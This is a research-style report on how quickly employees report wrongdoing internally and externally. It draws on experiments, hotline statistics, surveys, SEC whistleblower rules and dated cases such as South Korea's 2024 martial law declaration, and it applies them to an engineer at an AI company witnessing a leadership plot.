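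Butler and colleagues asked employees to decide in advance what they would do if their manager broke the law. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, and a report took effect in only three firms. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to binding promises than to reports made on discovering wrongdoing. Butler and colleagues cite a review of dozens of experiments in which effects found by asking in advance also appeared when people responded to real events. This supports the comparisons between conditions more than the percentages themselves.

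The game also removed the volunteer's dilemma. The computer picked one of the two employees at random and carried out that person's decision, so neither could rely on the other to report.

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) added retaliation. In this game, the manager could embezzle 50 points, and a third party then lost 90. The employee lost nothing but could report the embezzlement, which led to an investigation and a fine. The manager could then punish the employee by taking up to 30 of the employee's points, or show trust by handing over up to 60, since this amount tripled and the employee could return part of it.

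Some employees had immunity, meaning the manager couldn't take points from anyone who had reported. Others had anonymity, so the manager learned of a report only after deciding how to treat them. Protection led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports. With both kinds of protection, managers cooperated significantly less with their employees.

Wallmeier's explanation is that silence about embezzlement had served as a test of loyalty. Managers trusted employees more after embezzling and not being reported, and they lost this test once protection had deterred most embezzlement. A plotter in a company could use the same test deliberately by committing a minor violation in front of colleagues. If only those who kept quiet were then given sensitive access, the witnesses to later, serious wrongdoing would be people who had already stayed silent once.

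Other experiments suggest that rewards and protection have limits. Wallmeier cites a field experiment by Fiorin in which education workers became less willing to report absent colleagues when reporting earned money and had consequences for the absentee. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protection increased reporting but did not produce the improvements they had predicted in detecting and deterring misbehaviour. False reports, and the fact that each report was a less reliable guide to whether to act, explained only part of the shortfall.

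The strength of the evidence may influence where people report wrongdoing. Scheetz and Wall describe an experiment by Brink, Lowe and Victoravich (2013) in which a company offered a reward for reporting internally. The offer made people more inclined to report internally when the evidence was weak, but more inclined to go to the regulator when it was strong, perhaps because they thought they would then win the government's larger reward. This is consistent with people needing to be more certain before they report externally, although the participants may simply have misunderstood the law.

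### From willingness to days

The experimenters assigned rewards, essays and protections at random, so they can say that these caused the changes in willingness to report. But a change in willingness can accompany almost any change in delay. Suppose that without a reward, 20% of witnesses report, all within a month. With a reward, 40% report, but three-quarters of them wait a year for the fraud to grow. The reward has doubled the share who ever report but halved the share who report in the first month, from 20% to 10%, and an experiment that asked only whether people would report would detect only the increase.

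Games with repeated rounds come closer to measuring delay. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one by Bartuli and colleagues in which a manager receives money for a charity and can keep it for the firm instead. The employee learns what the manager did and can report each embezzlement or stay silent. A researcher could count the rounds before the first report and test whether a reward or the threat of punishment changed the number.

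Those rounds would still not convert into days, because an employee in a game has no lawyer to consult, no documents to gather and no compliance office to wait for. Reporting in Butler and colleagues' game cost $2.50, while an engineer at an AI company might lose a salary, company shares and the prospect of working in the field again. No ethics committee would let a researcher put that much at risk for several months to see when the engineer reported. Estimates in days have to come from people who faced the decision at work.

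## Surveys and hotline records of reports made inside organizations

The largest collection of measured delays comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and software for managing reports. Its data for 2025 cover 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. Almost all the reports were made internally, so the delays don't include the time between reporting internally and reporting outside the organization.

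### How NAVEX arrives at eight days

NAVEX's figure of 8 days from incident to report is the median of the organizations' median delays, so an organization with 12 reports counts as much as one with 12,000. The figure has stayed the same for three years, but it varies with the subject of the report. The table ranks organizations by median delay.

| Subject of report | Fastest quarter of organizations | Middle organization | Slowest quarter | Slowest tenth |
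|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and auditing | 5 days or less | 15 days | 47 days or more | 151 days or more |
| Misuse of assets | 4 days or less | 9 days | 29 days or more | 67 days or more |
| Business integrity | 3 days or less | 8 days | 22 days or more | 57 days or more |
| Workplace conduct | 3 days or less | 8 days | 19 days or more | 52 days or more |
| Environment, health and safety | 2 days or less | 5 days | 12 days or more | 37 days or more |

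At the median organization, people wait three times as long to report accounting problems as health and safety problems. In the slowest tenth of organizations, they wait about four times as long. Some of the variation among organizations is probably due to chance. Only about 2% of all reports concern accounting, so many organizations' accounting medians must be based on one or two reports.

A median of medians does not reflect most slow reports. Using each organization's mean instead of its median raises the figure to 24 days, and nearly 23% of organizations have a mean of 60 days or more.

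NAVEX's switch to medians also makes people seem to have become much faster at reporting. An article on JD Supra gives NAVEX's older figures as 36 days for 2020 and 27 for 2021, when it used only means. The switch accounts for more than half of the apparent drop from 36 days to a median of 8.

The recorded dates can also overstate how long employees wait. NAVEX's *When do people actually decide to make an internal report?* describes the 8 days as the gap between witnessing an incident and reporting it, but the count starts when the incident occurs. An employee who finds a false March invoice in June and reports it the same day would have a logged delay of three months.

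Repeated wrongdoing can produce the opposite error, making the delay look shorter than it was. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organization that surveys employees about misconduct, found in *Interpersonal Misconduct in the Workplace* (2018) that 62% of the abuse, harassment and discrimination that employees observed had happened on multiple occasions. Someone who has watched a manager bully people since January and reports it in June might give only the date of the latest incident, a week earlier. The log would then record a delay of one week instead of five months.

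A hotline record may also begin after the employee first reported the problem, because few people go to a hotline first. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), a report by the Ethics Resource Center, ECI's research arm, found that 56% of first reports go to the employee's supervisor, 26% to higher management and 5% to a hotline. Some organizations enter conversations with managers into NAVEX's system, but others enter only what arrives by phone or web form, so a supervisor there may have known about the problem for weeks before the recorded report.

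NAVEX has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells the hotlines and tailored versions of the benchmark. It describes reporting systems as "strong and widely used", but it also publishes the less flattering mean figures. A bigger concern is that the data cover only organizations that track reports and received at least ten in the year, so a company where everyone is too frightened to complain would not appear. North America accounts for 82% of the reports.

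### What employees say about their own delay

A survey can reach people who never used a hotline. The best-known figures on timing come from ECI's Global Business Ethics Survey. *Ethics Brief* (2022), a leaflet from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians (EBCI) Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, quotes them and attributes them to an ECI statistic of November 2021. According to the leaflet, 70% reported within one week and another 15% waited up to a month.

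The leaflet gives the 70% as a share of "those who observed misconduct", which would mean that 85% of all witnesses had reported within a month. But in ECI's global figures for 2020, the likely source of the data, only 68% of witnesses reported at all. The percentages therefore probably refer to people who reported. If so, of every 100 witnesses, about 48 reported within a week, another 10 within a month, and 10 more after that, while 32 had not reported by the time of the survey.

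ECI's newer publications, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), which covers 42 countries, and its 2024 US counterpart, give the share of witnesses who reported but not how long they took to do so. The 2023 publication cites earlier ECI research showing that the first retaliation comes within three weeks of a report. The median case in NAVEX's data takes longer than that to close, and the medians for accounting and bribery cases are 40 and 68 days. An employee who reports internally may well face retaliation before learning the outcome.

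### Why both sources miss the slowest reporters

In both the survey and the hotline records, a typical internal report comes after about a week. This similarity provides very little information about people who take a year to report.

ECI asks about misconduct that employees observed in the past 12 months. If their observations are spread evenly over the year, 98% of people who need a week to report will have done so by the day of the survey, compared with 25% of those who need nine months. The survey counts the other 75% as non-reporters, even though they will report later. It also can't record any report made more than a year after the observation. ECI surveys only people who currently have a job, so it misses those who resigned or lost their job over what they saw and haven't found a new one.

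Hotline records have no such cut-off, since a report made in 2025 can concern something that happened in 2015. They therefore include slow cases, but these hardly affect the median. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 reports concern ordinary misconduct and have a median delay of 8 days, while the other ten concern fraud by top executives and were each made after two years. The median for all 1,000 is still about 8 days. The ten slow reports add about a week to the mean, which a reader could easily attribute to a few old grievances. The records leave out witnesses who went straight to a regulator or told nobody.

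### How many witnesses say nothing

Estimates of the share of witnesses who report vary widely. ECI surveyed 75,495 people for its global survey of 2022–23 and 2,845 private-sector employees for its US report covering the same period. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies in 58 countries. Gallup found that 23% of employees had witnessed or known of unethical behaviour. *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* found in the early 1980s that about 45% of US federal employees had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year.

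| Survey | What the witness had seen or known of | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 42 countries | Any of 26 listed types of misconduct | 72% |
| ECI, United States | Specific types of misconduct | 64% |
| Ethisphere | Misconduct | About 50% |
| Gallup | Unethical behaviour | 43% |
| *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* | Fraud, waste or mismanagement | 30% |

Reporting rates differ partly because surveys word their questions differently. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 65% of people who said they had observed misconduct said they had reported it. The rate fell to 52% when the researchers asked about specific behaviours one by one, partly because people don't recognize everything on the list as misconduct. A looser question can raise the rate. ECI's *Stat of the Week* (2022) gives 86% as the share of US witnesses in the 2020 survey who reported "all or some" of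 what they saw, while ECI's US report gives 71% for the same year.

The trend isn't clear either. ECI's global reporting rate rose by four percentage points between 2020 and 2023, but its US rate fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023. In the United States, reporting fell for all 21 types of misconduct surveyed, and some of the steepest falls were for illegal acts. Reporting of falsified financial information, for instance, fell by 35%.

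The longest record of how often insiders stay silent comes from federal employees, although much of it is old. GAO cites a survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, in which 69% of those who knew of misconduct in 1983 had not reported it, almost the same share as in the Board's 1980 survey. The Board's more recent surveys have also asked about reprisals. Of 14,000 federal employees surveyed in 2016, 14.3% perceived reprisal for whistleblowing, up from 8.1% in 2010, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

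As in the experiments, people expect to report more often than they do. According to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but less than half of those who witness it do. This gap is much smaller than the one between predicted and actual reporting in the Amsterdam experiment (64.5% and 9.4%). Employees may be better at predicting their behaviour in familiar situations, or many of the incidents may have been easier to report than a professor's dangerous study.

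### The reasons they give

Most surveys find that people keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen or because they fear retaliation. The Ethics Resource Center's 2005 survey let people give several reasons.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of silent witnesses |
|---|---|
| Nobody would take corrective action | 59% |
| Fear of retaliation | 46% |
| Fear that the report would not stay anonymous | 39% |
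| Somebody else would report it | 24% |
| Did not know whom to contact | 18% |

Gallup found the same order, with 22% expecting no action and 20% afraid of retaliation. Another 9% had reported something before and regretted it. In the 1983 federal survey, the main reason, given by 53%, was that nobody would correct the problem. This supports Near and Miceli's suspicion that people think about effectiveness before retaliation. Ethisphere, however, puts fear first. In a sense, so does Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), in which 33% of more than 1,000 Americans said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. But Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and its question was hypothetical.

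The fear of retaliation has some basis. In ECI's surveys, 46% of people who reported misconduct worldwide, and 49% in the United States, said they had suffered retaliation. The most common forms in the United States were mild, such as being ignored by colleagues or a supervisor. Organizations in NAVEX's data upheld 16% of retaliation complaints, while the median organization upheld 44% of all reports.

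Some employees say they stayed silent because they believed somebody else would report, an example of the volunteer's dilemma. About a quarter of silent witnesses gave this reason, and 49% of those who did report said they had felt that no one else would.

Doubt about the facts is missing from these lists, though it was central to the models of waiting for evidence. Surveys are poorly suited to detecting it because they ask about silence only among people who say they observed misconduct. An engineer who still half believes the cover story might say they had observed none. The Ethics Resource Center found that more than twice as many people had seen at least one of the specific behaviours on its list as said they had seen misconduct. Some of those who saw a listed behaviour but did not say they had seen misconduct may have missed the ethical problem, and some may have been unsure what they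 saw.

Loyalty to colleagues is also missing from the survey answers, although people who had kept quiet about someone they knew gave it great weight when Waytz and colleagues asked them. Perhaps the pollsters didn't offer it as an answer. Witnesses who feel attached to their company do seem more likely to report. In the 2011 survey, 72% of witnesses who shared their company's values reported what they saw, compared with 41% of those who did not. Similarly, 70% of witnesses who planned to stay for three years or more reported, compared with 57% of those who expected to leave sooner.

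### Does eight days apply to wrongdoing at the top?

The figure for ordinary misconduct may not hold for a chief executive's secret plan, but there are some reasons to expect a fast report. The 5-day median for health and safety reports suggests that people tend to report dangers quickly, and people are more likely to report serious acts than trivial ones. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 68% of those who saw bribes to public officials reported them, while only 34% of those who saw colleagues do personal business on company time reported it. These rates can be unstable. The rate for insider trading was 65% in 2011 but 16% in 2009. When asked what would make them report outside the company, 82% of employees chose "a big enough crime", though that is only a stated intention.

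Senior people might also be quicker to report misconduct. In the same survey, 80% of managers who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 54% of other employees. But most managers' reports probably concern people at or below their own level, who are much safer to report than a superior who has committed a crime.

In the *Global Integrity Report* by the accounting firm EY, however, 43% of board members said that in the past two years they had kept quiet about a concern over misconduct, compared with 19% of employees. Four in ten board members had suffered retaliation for reporting or seen someone else suffer it. These percentages include people who saw no misconduct, and board members may come across more of it than employees do. Still, the figures suggest that people near the top don't find it easy to speak up. In EY's *Global Integrity Report 2022*, 42% of board members agreed that their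 organization tolerates unethical behaviour by senior people or high performers.

The longer delay for accounting matters is the best clue in the hotline data, because accounting fraud is more like a covert plot than bullying is. People hide it, and a witness may need documents and expertise to recognize it. NAVEX similarly says that accounting problems are more abstract and harder to confirm, and that some employees wait until they have a lawyer or an irrefutable record. But the count starts at the incident, and some of the 15 days may have passed before anybody noticed, so the extra week is an uncertain measure of how much longer people hesitate. Most accounting reports also presumably concern smaller matters than fraud by a chief executive.

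The 8-day median is therefore a poor estimate of the delay in reporting grave wrongdoing by leaders. The accounting figures are a better starting point, but they probably underestimate it too, because a plot's leaders would have more power to punish a witness, and more reason to prepare a cover story, than the typical subject of an accounting complaint.

If there are several witnesses, an early warning is possible even when the typical witness is slow to report. Suppose, generously, that 64% of witnesses to a plot would eventually report it internally, as in ECI's US survey, and that half of those would do so within 15 days. Each witness then has a 32% chance of reporting in that time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 69% with three witnesses and 85% with five. However, in the Ethics Resource Center's data, 82% of first reports go to a supervisor or higher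 management, and only 3% go to someone outside the company. In a plot by the chief executive, a prompt report to management could warn the plotters before it warned anyone who could stop them.

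## Records of people who went to regulators and advice lines

Most people who report misconduct tell a manager first, but surveys rarely show what they do next if the manager fails to act. Advice lines, independent services that counsel people on whether and how to report, can follow them for longer because many clients call more than once. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) used the files of a British advice line to trace 868 people from one report to the next in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*.

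### From the line manager to the regulator

The charity Public Concern at Work ran the advice line, and its advisers took notes on each caller's story. Vandekerckhove and Phillips took 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010 and excluded 132 in which the caller had only said they intended to raise the concern. For the rest, they coded up to four attempts to raise it. They recorded whom the caller had told, how managers treated the caller and what happened to the wrongdoing. To make the coding consistent, two researchers separately coded the same 90 files and discussed their differences until they had resolved them all.

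Few of the callers had jobs like an AI engineer's. About 29% worked in health or social care, and only 12 of the 1,000 in science or technology. But in 72% of cases the wrongdoer ranked above the caller, as a chief executive leading a plot would.

| Whom the caller told | First attempt (868 people) | Second attempt (484) | Third attempt (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoer | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 4% |
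| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| Trade union | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Another outside body, such as the police or a professional association | 2% | 11% | 13% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because a few callers told journalists, customers or other people. Overall, about 90% of first attempts were internal, compared with 72% of second and 60% of third attempts. Only 22 people made a fourth attempt, and half of them went outside their organization.

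With each attempt to report, people seem to look for someone more independent, who may still be inside the organization. A quarter of third attempts were formal grievances. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think grievances are unsuitable for whistleblowing because employees must prove their own complaint, whereas a witness should only have to pass on information. An engineer who filed a grievance about missing logs might spend weeks collecting proof that an investigator could get in an afternoon.

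Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people generally make two or even three internal attempts before an external one, if they go outside at all. But one internal attempt seems more common in their own counts. Of the 93 people whose last recorded report was to a regulator, 18 had gone there directly and 39 had first told a line manager or higher management once. Five had gone from line manager to higher management to regulator, the most common longer route. The other 31 took routes too rare to be listed. About three-quarters of all external attempts in the sample were a caller's first or second attempt, so at most one internal attempt came before each of them.

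But the files may make the process look shorter than it was. They end with the person's last call to the advice line, so someone who told a regulator a year later is counted as never having gone outside the organization. Rothschild and Miethe, cited by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that people considered outside authorities only after raising the matter internally twice. In two surveys of Australian public servants, the average number of attempts was 1.9 and 4.3. In that research, 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organization and 90% stayed there.

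### What the internal attempts achieve

Few of these callers were satisfied with the result of reporting internally. Of those who first told their line manager and described the result, 11% said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had high expectations of an investigation. This share was 20% among those who first told higher management and 53% among those who first told a regulator, though the last group had only 19 people. Of the 32 who told a regulator at their second attempt, 59% gave one of these answers.

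These figures exaggerate how often managers fail, because an employee whose manager solves the problem has little reason to call an advice line. But they show why the escalation stage can last so long. Some callers went to higher management twice, or returned there after trying the compliance department. Vandekerckhove and Phillips take this as a sign that people keep assuming their leaders act in good faith until several disappointing responses change their minds. A plotter could exploit this by replying politely but inconclusively each time.

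Open retaliation might have the opposite effect. Rothschild and Miethe found that attempts to discredit or punish employees often turned them into persistent opponents of management. An employee who has lost the job also has less to lose by reporting outside the organization. Of the 331 advice-line callers who described how management had treated them after their first report, 29% had been dismissed and only 7% had received support. The dismissal rate was higher among managers (35%) than among unskilled workers (23%). Dismissal also cuts off access to evidence, so a fired engineer who had copied nothing might go to a regulator sooner but with a weaker case.

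### How long the callers had known

The study has no data on the time between attempts. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story*, a report on the same files by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, gives the duration of the wrongdoing in 530 cases, which is a rough upper limit on how long callers had known about it.

| How long the wrongdoing had lasted | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Had not started yet | 10% |
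| Less than 1 month | 13% |
| 1 to 6 months | 30% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 33% |
| 2 to 5 years | 10% |
| More than 5 years | 4% |

In 43% of the cases, the wrongdoing had started within the previous six months. Since only about 13% of all callers had not yet told anyone, most of the callers in these recent cases must have noticed the problem, raised it at least once and sought advice within six months. But most of them had not yet reported it outside their organization.

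The longer durations are less informative. Someone who calls about a five-year-old fraud may have discovered it last week, and 39% of the callers had worked for their employer for less than two years. The table therefore shows that many people take their first steps within months, but it doesn't show how long the slower ones take.

### People who received awards from the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hears from people later, once they have decided to report outside their organization. For several years, it published the share of successful whistleblowers who had first tried to resolve the matter with their employer. The share was about 85% in the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2019 Annual Report to Congress* (2019) and about 80% in its 2015 report, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Whistleblower Reports Continue to Increase* (2015) and an article on Mondaq (2016). The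 law firm Jackson Lewis gives the 2021 figure.

| Annual report | Share of award recipients who were current or former insiders | Share of those insiders who raised the matter inside or knew that the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Almost half | About 80% |
| 2019 | About 69% | About 85% |
| 2021 | About 60% | Over 75% |

The second column matters because outsiders can also receive awards. By 2019, 67 people had received one, and about 46 of them were insiders, so the 85% is roughly 39 people. As of 2015, there had been 22 recipients, and the 80% is about eight people.

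The 85% is also larger than the share who reported internally, because it includes insiders who "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew of the violations". An employee who heard the head of compliance discuss a fraud, said nothing and went straight to the SEC would be counted.

Award recipients are also a tiny minority of tipsters. By 2019, the SEC had received over 33,300 tips, about 500 for every recipient. People who have spent months raising a problem inside their company may have collected better evidence, which would make them more common among recipients than among tipsters. They also have a reason to mention their internal reports, because taking part in a company's compliance system can increase the award.

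The number of tips doesn't reliably show how many people sent them. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two individuals sent about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips and more than 14,000 of the previous year's. Without theirs, the 2024 total falls from 24,980 to about 11,000, and the estimated workload for each employee who sorts tips falls from between 500 and 830 to between 220 and 370, assuming that the staff can set the duplicates aside quickly.

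The SEC dropped the internal-first share from its 2022 report. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, notes that every report since 2014 had included it and that the SEC did not explain the omission. Confidentiality is an unlikely reason, because the share could hardly identify any individual whistleblower. Platt suggests other possible reasons, including a staff shortage, unreliable records and a wish to hide something embarrassing, but has no evidence to choose between them. The 2025 report also omits the share.

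### How the SEC's rules affect the timing

Rules about awards give employees several reasons to report earlier or later. Under one rule, if employees report to their company first and take the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats them as having reported on the earlier date. An employee who tells the compliance office on 1 March and the SEC on 20 June, 111 days later, counts as having reported before somebody who contacted the SEC in April.

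The employee can also get credit for what the company finds. In May 2019, the SEC announced an award of more than $4.5 million to someone whose internal report led the company to investigate and then report itself to the authorities. The whistleblower had sent the SEC the same allegations within 120 days of telling the company, though the SEC's staff never spoke to the whistleblower or their lawyer. It was the first award under this part of the 120-day rule.

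For directors, officers, internal auditors and compliance staff, the same 120 days can be a waiting period. If they learned of the wrongdoing through certain parts of their job, such as an internal report or an audit, they generally qualify for an award only if they wait 120 days after telling the appropriate people in the company, or after learning of it themselves if those people already knew. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can still contact the SEC on the first day, but they may lose the award if they do.

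This waiting period affects people who are likely to hear of wrongdoing early. If an engineer reports missing logs to an auditor, the auditor may be the second person in the company with a good reason to suspect a plot. An auditor who wanted an award and did not know about the exceptions might wait four months, far longer than the plot takes in the AI Futures Project's story.

The SEC also reduces awards, which range from 10% to 30% of the money collected, for people who delay unreasonably. In its 2025 fiscal year, 48 people received awards, and the SEC reduced eight awards for delay. It wants early reports so that it can protect investors, gather evidence while it is still available and bring claims before the legal deadline. The reductions also give people a reason to report a fraud before it grows. Some managers in Scheetz and Wall's study seemed inclined to let a fraud grow in the hope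 of a larger award.

The penalty would be more useful for estimating delays if the SEC said how long people had waited. Its 2019 report describes several awards in terms of speed without giving any dates:

| Award announced or issued | Amount | What the SEC said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | More than $4.5 million | Reported to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company |
| June 2019 | $3 million, shared | Took part in the firm's compliance process "promptly after learning of the misconduct" |
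| July 2019 | $500,000 | "Expeditious reporting" |
| September 2019 | More than $38,000 | "Quick reporting" |

Only the first row gives a number, and it is an upper limit on the time between the internal and external reports. The other rows could refer to three days or three months. Platt notes that the SEC generally reveals nothing about the timing of a successful tip, even though it must know much about that timing to decide that a delay was unreasonable.

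### When an external report became a condition of protection

A Supreme Court case changed the incentives for people who prefer to report to their company first. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, lost his job after reporting suspected securities law violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Court ruled that the Dodd–Frank Act protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The SEC had previously interpreted the law as also protecting people who reported only internally.

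Other laws still protect some internal reports, but the ruling makes the order of events important. An employee who tells a manager on Monday and plans to contact the SEC on Friday lacks this form of protection if the company fires them on Wednesday. Reporting to both on the same day, or to the SEC first, is safer. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) that the SEC's rule changes of December 2020, which put the ruling into effect, could encourage people to go to the SEC first.

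It is hard to tell whether they did. The share of insiders who had first reported to their company, or knew it was already aware of the wrongdoing, was lower in 2021 than in 2019, but this is weak evidence of a change. Several years can pass between a tip and an award, so many people who received awards by 2021 probably sent their tips before the ruling. The SEC stopped publishing the share around the time any effect would have started to show.

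The ruling also concerns only possible violations of securities law. An engineer who suspects a power grab might have evidence that the company misled its investors, but might equally have seen something alarming that no securities rule covers. In that case, the engineer would not have the same reason to contact the SEC early.

### Lawsuits over fraud against the government

Lawsuits are among the slowest ways to report wrongdoing outside an organization. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and receive part of the money recovered. The complaint is sealed from the public at first while the Justice Department investigates.

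Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 17 fraud cases against drug manufacturers settled between 2001 and 2009. They identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they sued. Eighteen of these 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally. One went to the head of the department and two national directors, then to an executive vice president, and finally to the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president. Twelve insiders said their superiors had dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed, and four said they had been assured the conduct was legal.

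Only six of the 26 had set out to sue under the False Claims Act. The others came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue. Part of their delay passed before they knew this way of reporting existed.

Sixteen of the 22 insiders became aware of the fraud when they started a new job, ten by joining the company and six through promotion. Newcomers may notice things their colleagues have come to accept and feel less loyalty to the people involved. A plotter who gave sensitive access only to long-serving staff would avoid this kind of witness.

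Once a whistleblower had filed, the case took an average of 4.9 years to close, with a range of one to nine years, but this time belongs to the response stage. Kesselheim and colleagues do not report how long the whistleblowers took to file after discovering the fraud. In the case that Scheetz and Wall describe, the whistleblower filed about three years after contacting lawyers, so that person's reporting delay was at least about three years.

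All 17 cases ended with the company paying, and the people interviewed were often recalling events from years earlier. People whose lawsuits failed might describe a different route, and might have gone to court sooner, with less evidence.

The whistleblowers' advice to others shows how a lawsuit encourages people to wait. One told them to be "200%" certain of their facts, and another to sue only as "an absolute last resort" after trying to change things internally. A third suggested a faster route for anyone who couldn't go through five years of turmoil: find a new job and send the Justice Department an anonymous letter with whatever documents they could gather. A letter would suit a witness to a power grab better than a lawsuit, since the witness would be trying to alert somebody quickly rather than recover money.

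### A rough estimate of the delay

None of these records measures the whole time from noticing wrongdoing to reporting it outside, but combining them with the hotline data gives a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that a witness waits NAVEX's median delay before the first internal report (8 days, or 15 for accounting matters), gives each internal attempt the median time a case takes to close (28 or 40 days), and moves on the next day if it fails.

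| Internal attempts before going outside | Ordinary misconduct | Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 15 days |
| One | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Two | 9 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Three | 13 weeks | 19 weeks |

The usual one to three attempts would therefore take one to five months. Many witnesses would take longer, because they would hesitate again before each new attempt or stop to collect evidence and find a lawyer. Some would be faster, because a manager who refuses to listen can end an attempt in five minutes. The estimate is consistent with the advice-line files, in which many people had raised a concern internally within six months of the start of the wrongdoing. It is also consistent with the 120 days the SEC allows between an internal and an external report, although lawsuits can take years longer.

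Witnesses can report externally within two weeks, but they usually have to skip the internal attempts or set a short deadline for them. Skipping or shortening these attempts would save more time than getting people to speak up sooner. If an engineer raised the missing logs after one day instead of eight, outsiders would hear about them a week sooner, compared with more than three weeks sooner if the engineer gave the manager three days to explain them instead of the usual 28.

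## Dated cases from government and business

The estimate of one to five months combines figures from different groups of people, but a single well-documented case can show one person's whole delay. Beri and Baker's 30 cases cover 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

At least 67% of the insiders first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The share would be about 83% if all five cases without usable dates were also reported within a year. Counting in years also doesn't distinguish someone who reported on day 3 from someone who reported on day 300.

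Missing information also explains the ranges elsewhere in the study. Beri and Baker found clear retaliation in 17 cases (57%) and could not rule it out in three more, which would bring the share to 67%. Between 27% and 37% of the whistleblowers suffered harassment, 20–30% unfair dismissal and 13–23% death threats. This treatment is harsher than the snubs that ECI's surveys mostly found, perhaps because cases involving death threats are more likely to become famous. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half the sample and helped those of at least 17%.

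It is harder to find out why these people hesitated, because journalists and biographers tend to record why somebody spoke up and say less about the doubts that person overcame. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, but either share could be as high as 83%.

The even split between internal and external first reports is surprising. About 90% of first attempts by callers to the British advice line were internal, and most insiders who won SEC awards had raised the matter at work or knew that the company was aware of it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if 80% of notable whistleblowers had started internally, fewer than one in 4,000 random samples of 30 would include as few as 15 who had.

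Most of the difference probably arises because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, which leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem. The sample also includes people who leaked government secrets, such as Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, and at least one outsider, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but never worked for him. At least 90% of the sample were insiders, which some websites have misread as 90% having first reported internally.

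### Six cases with dates

The records of six other cases are good enough to separate the stages.

| Case | When the insider knew | First internal report | First external report | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea | Night of 3 December 2024 | That night, by his own account | 6 December | 6 December |
| US president's call with Ukraine | 26 July 2019 | The following week | Days before 12 August | 26 September (full complaint) |
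| Abu Ghraib prison | January 2004 | 13 January | 16 January, by the Army | 28 April (photographs) |
| WorldCom | Late May 2002 | 12 June | 25 June, by the company | 25 June |
| Theranos | By early 2014 | Early 2014 | March 2014 | October 2015 |
| FTX | September 2022 or earlier | September 2022 | 9 November 2022 | 2–11 November 2022 |

In four of the six cases, someone outside the organization heard about the wrongdoing within about a month. But each case also had insiders who knew about it without reporting it, some for much longer.

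### Two presidents on the telephone

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon phoned him at 10:53 p.m. Soon after, the head of military counterintelligence called and read out the names of people to arrest that night. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note*, Hong wondered whether the man was insane and stopped writing the names down.

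On Friday 6 December, Hong told the chair of parliament's intelligence committee about the planned arrests, whose targets included the leaders of both main parties and the speaker of parliament. An opposition lawmaker passed Hong's account to reporters the same day, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Yoon had already fired Hong, allegedly for refusing to carry out the arrests, and then appointed a successor that Friday, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon names new NIS first deputy director after martial law incident* (2024).

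Hong's delay of less than three days is very short compared with those in the surveys and official records, but it was still too long to stop the arrests. He would have had to report within a few hours, because parliament voted to end martial law in the early hours of 4 December. The plan failed because Yoon had to announce it, which let lawmakers respond without a whistleblower. Hong's evidence mattered later, when parliament and the Constitutional Court considered whether to remove Yoon from office.

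Hong's superior, agency director Cho Tae-yong, had even more reason to speak because the law requires the director to report to parliament. A special counsel accused Cho of knowing about the declaration before Yoon announced it, and of staying silent even after hearing that troops were moving to arrest the party leaders, according to Asia News Network's *Martial law probe arrests South Korean ex-spy chief Cho, ex-PM Hwang*. The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition* reported that Hong says he told Cho about the orders himself, which Cho denies.

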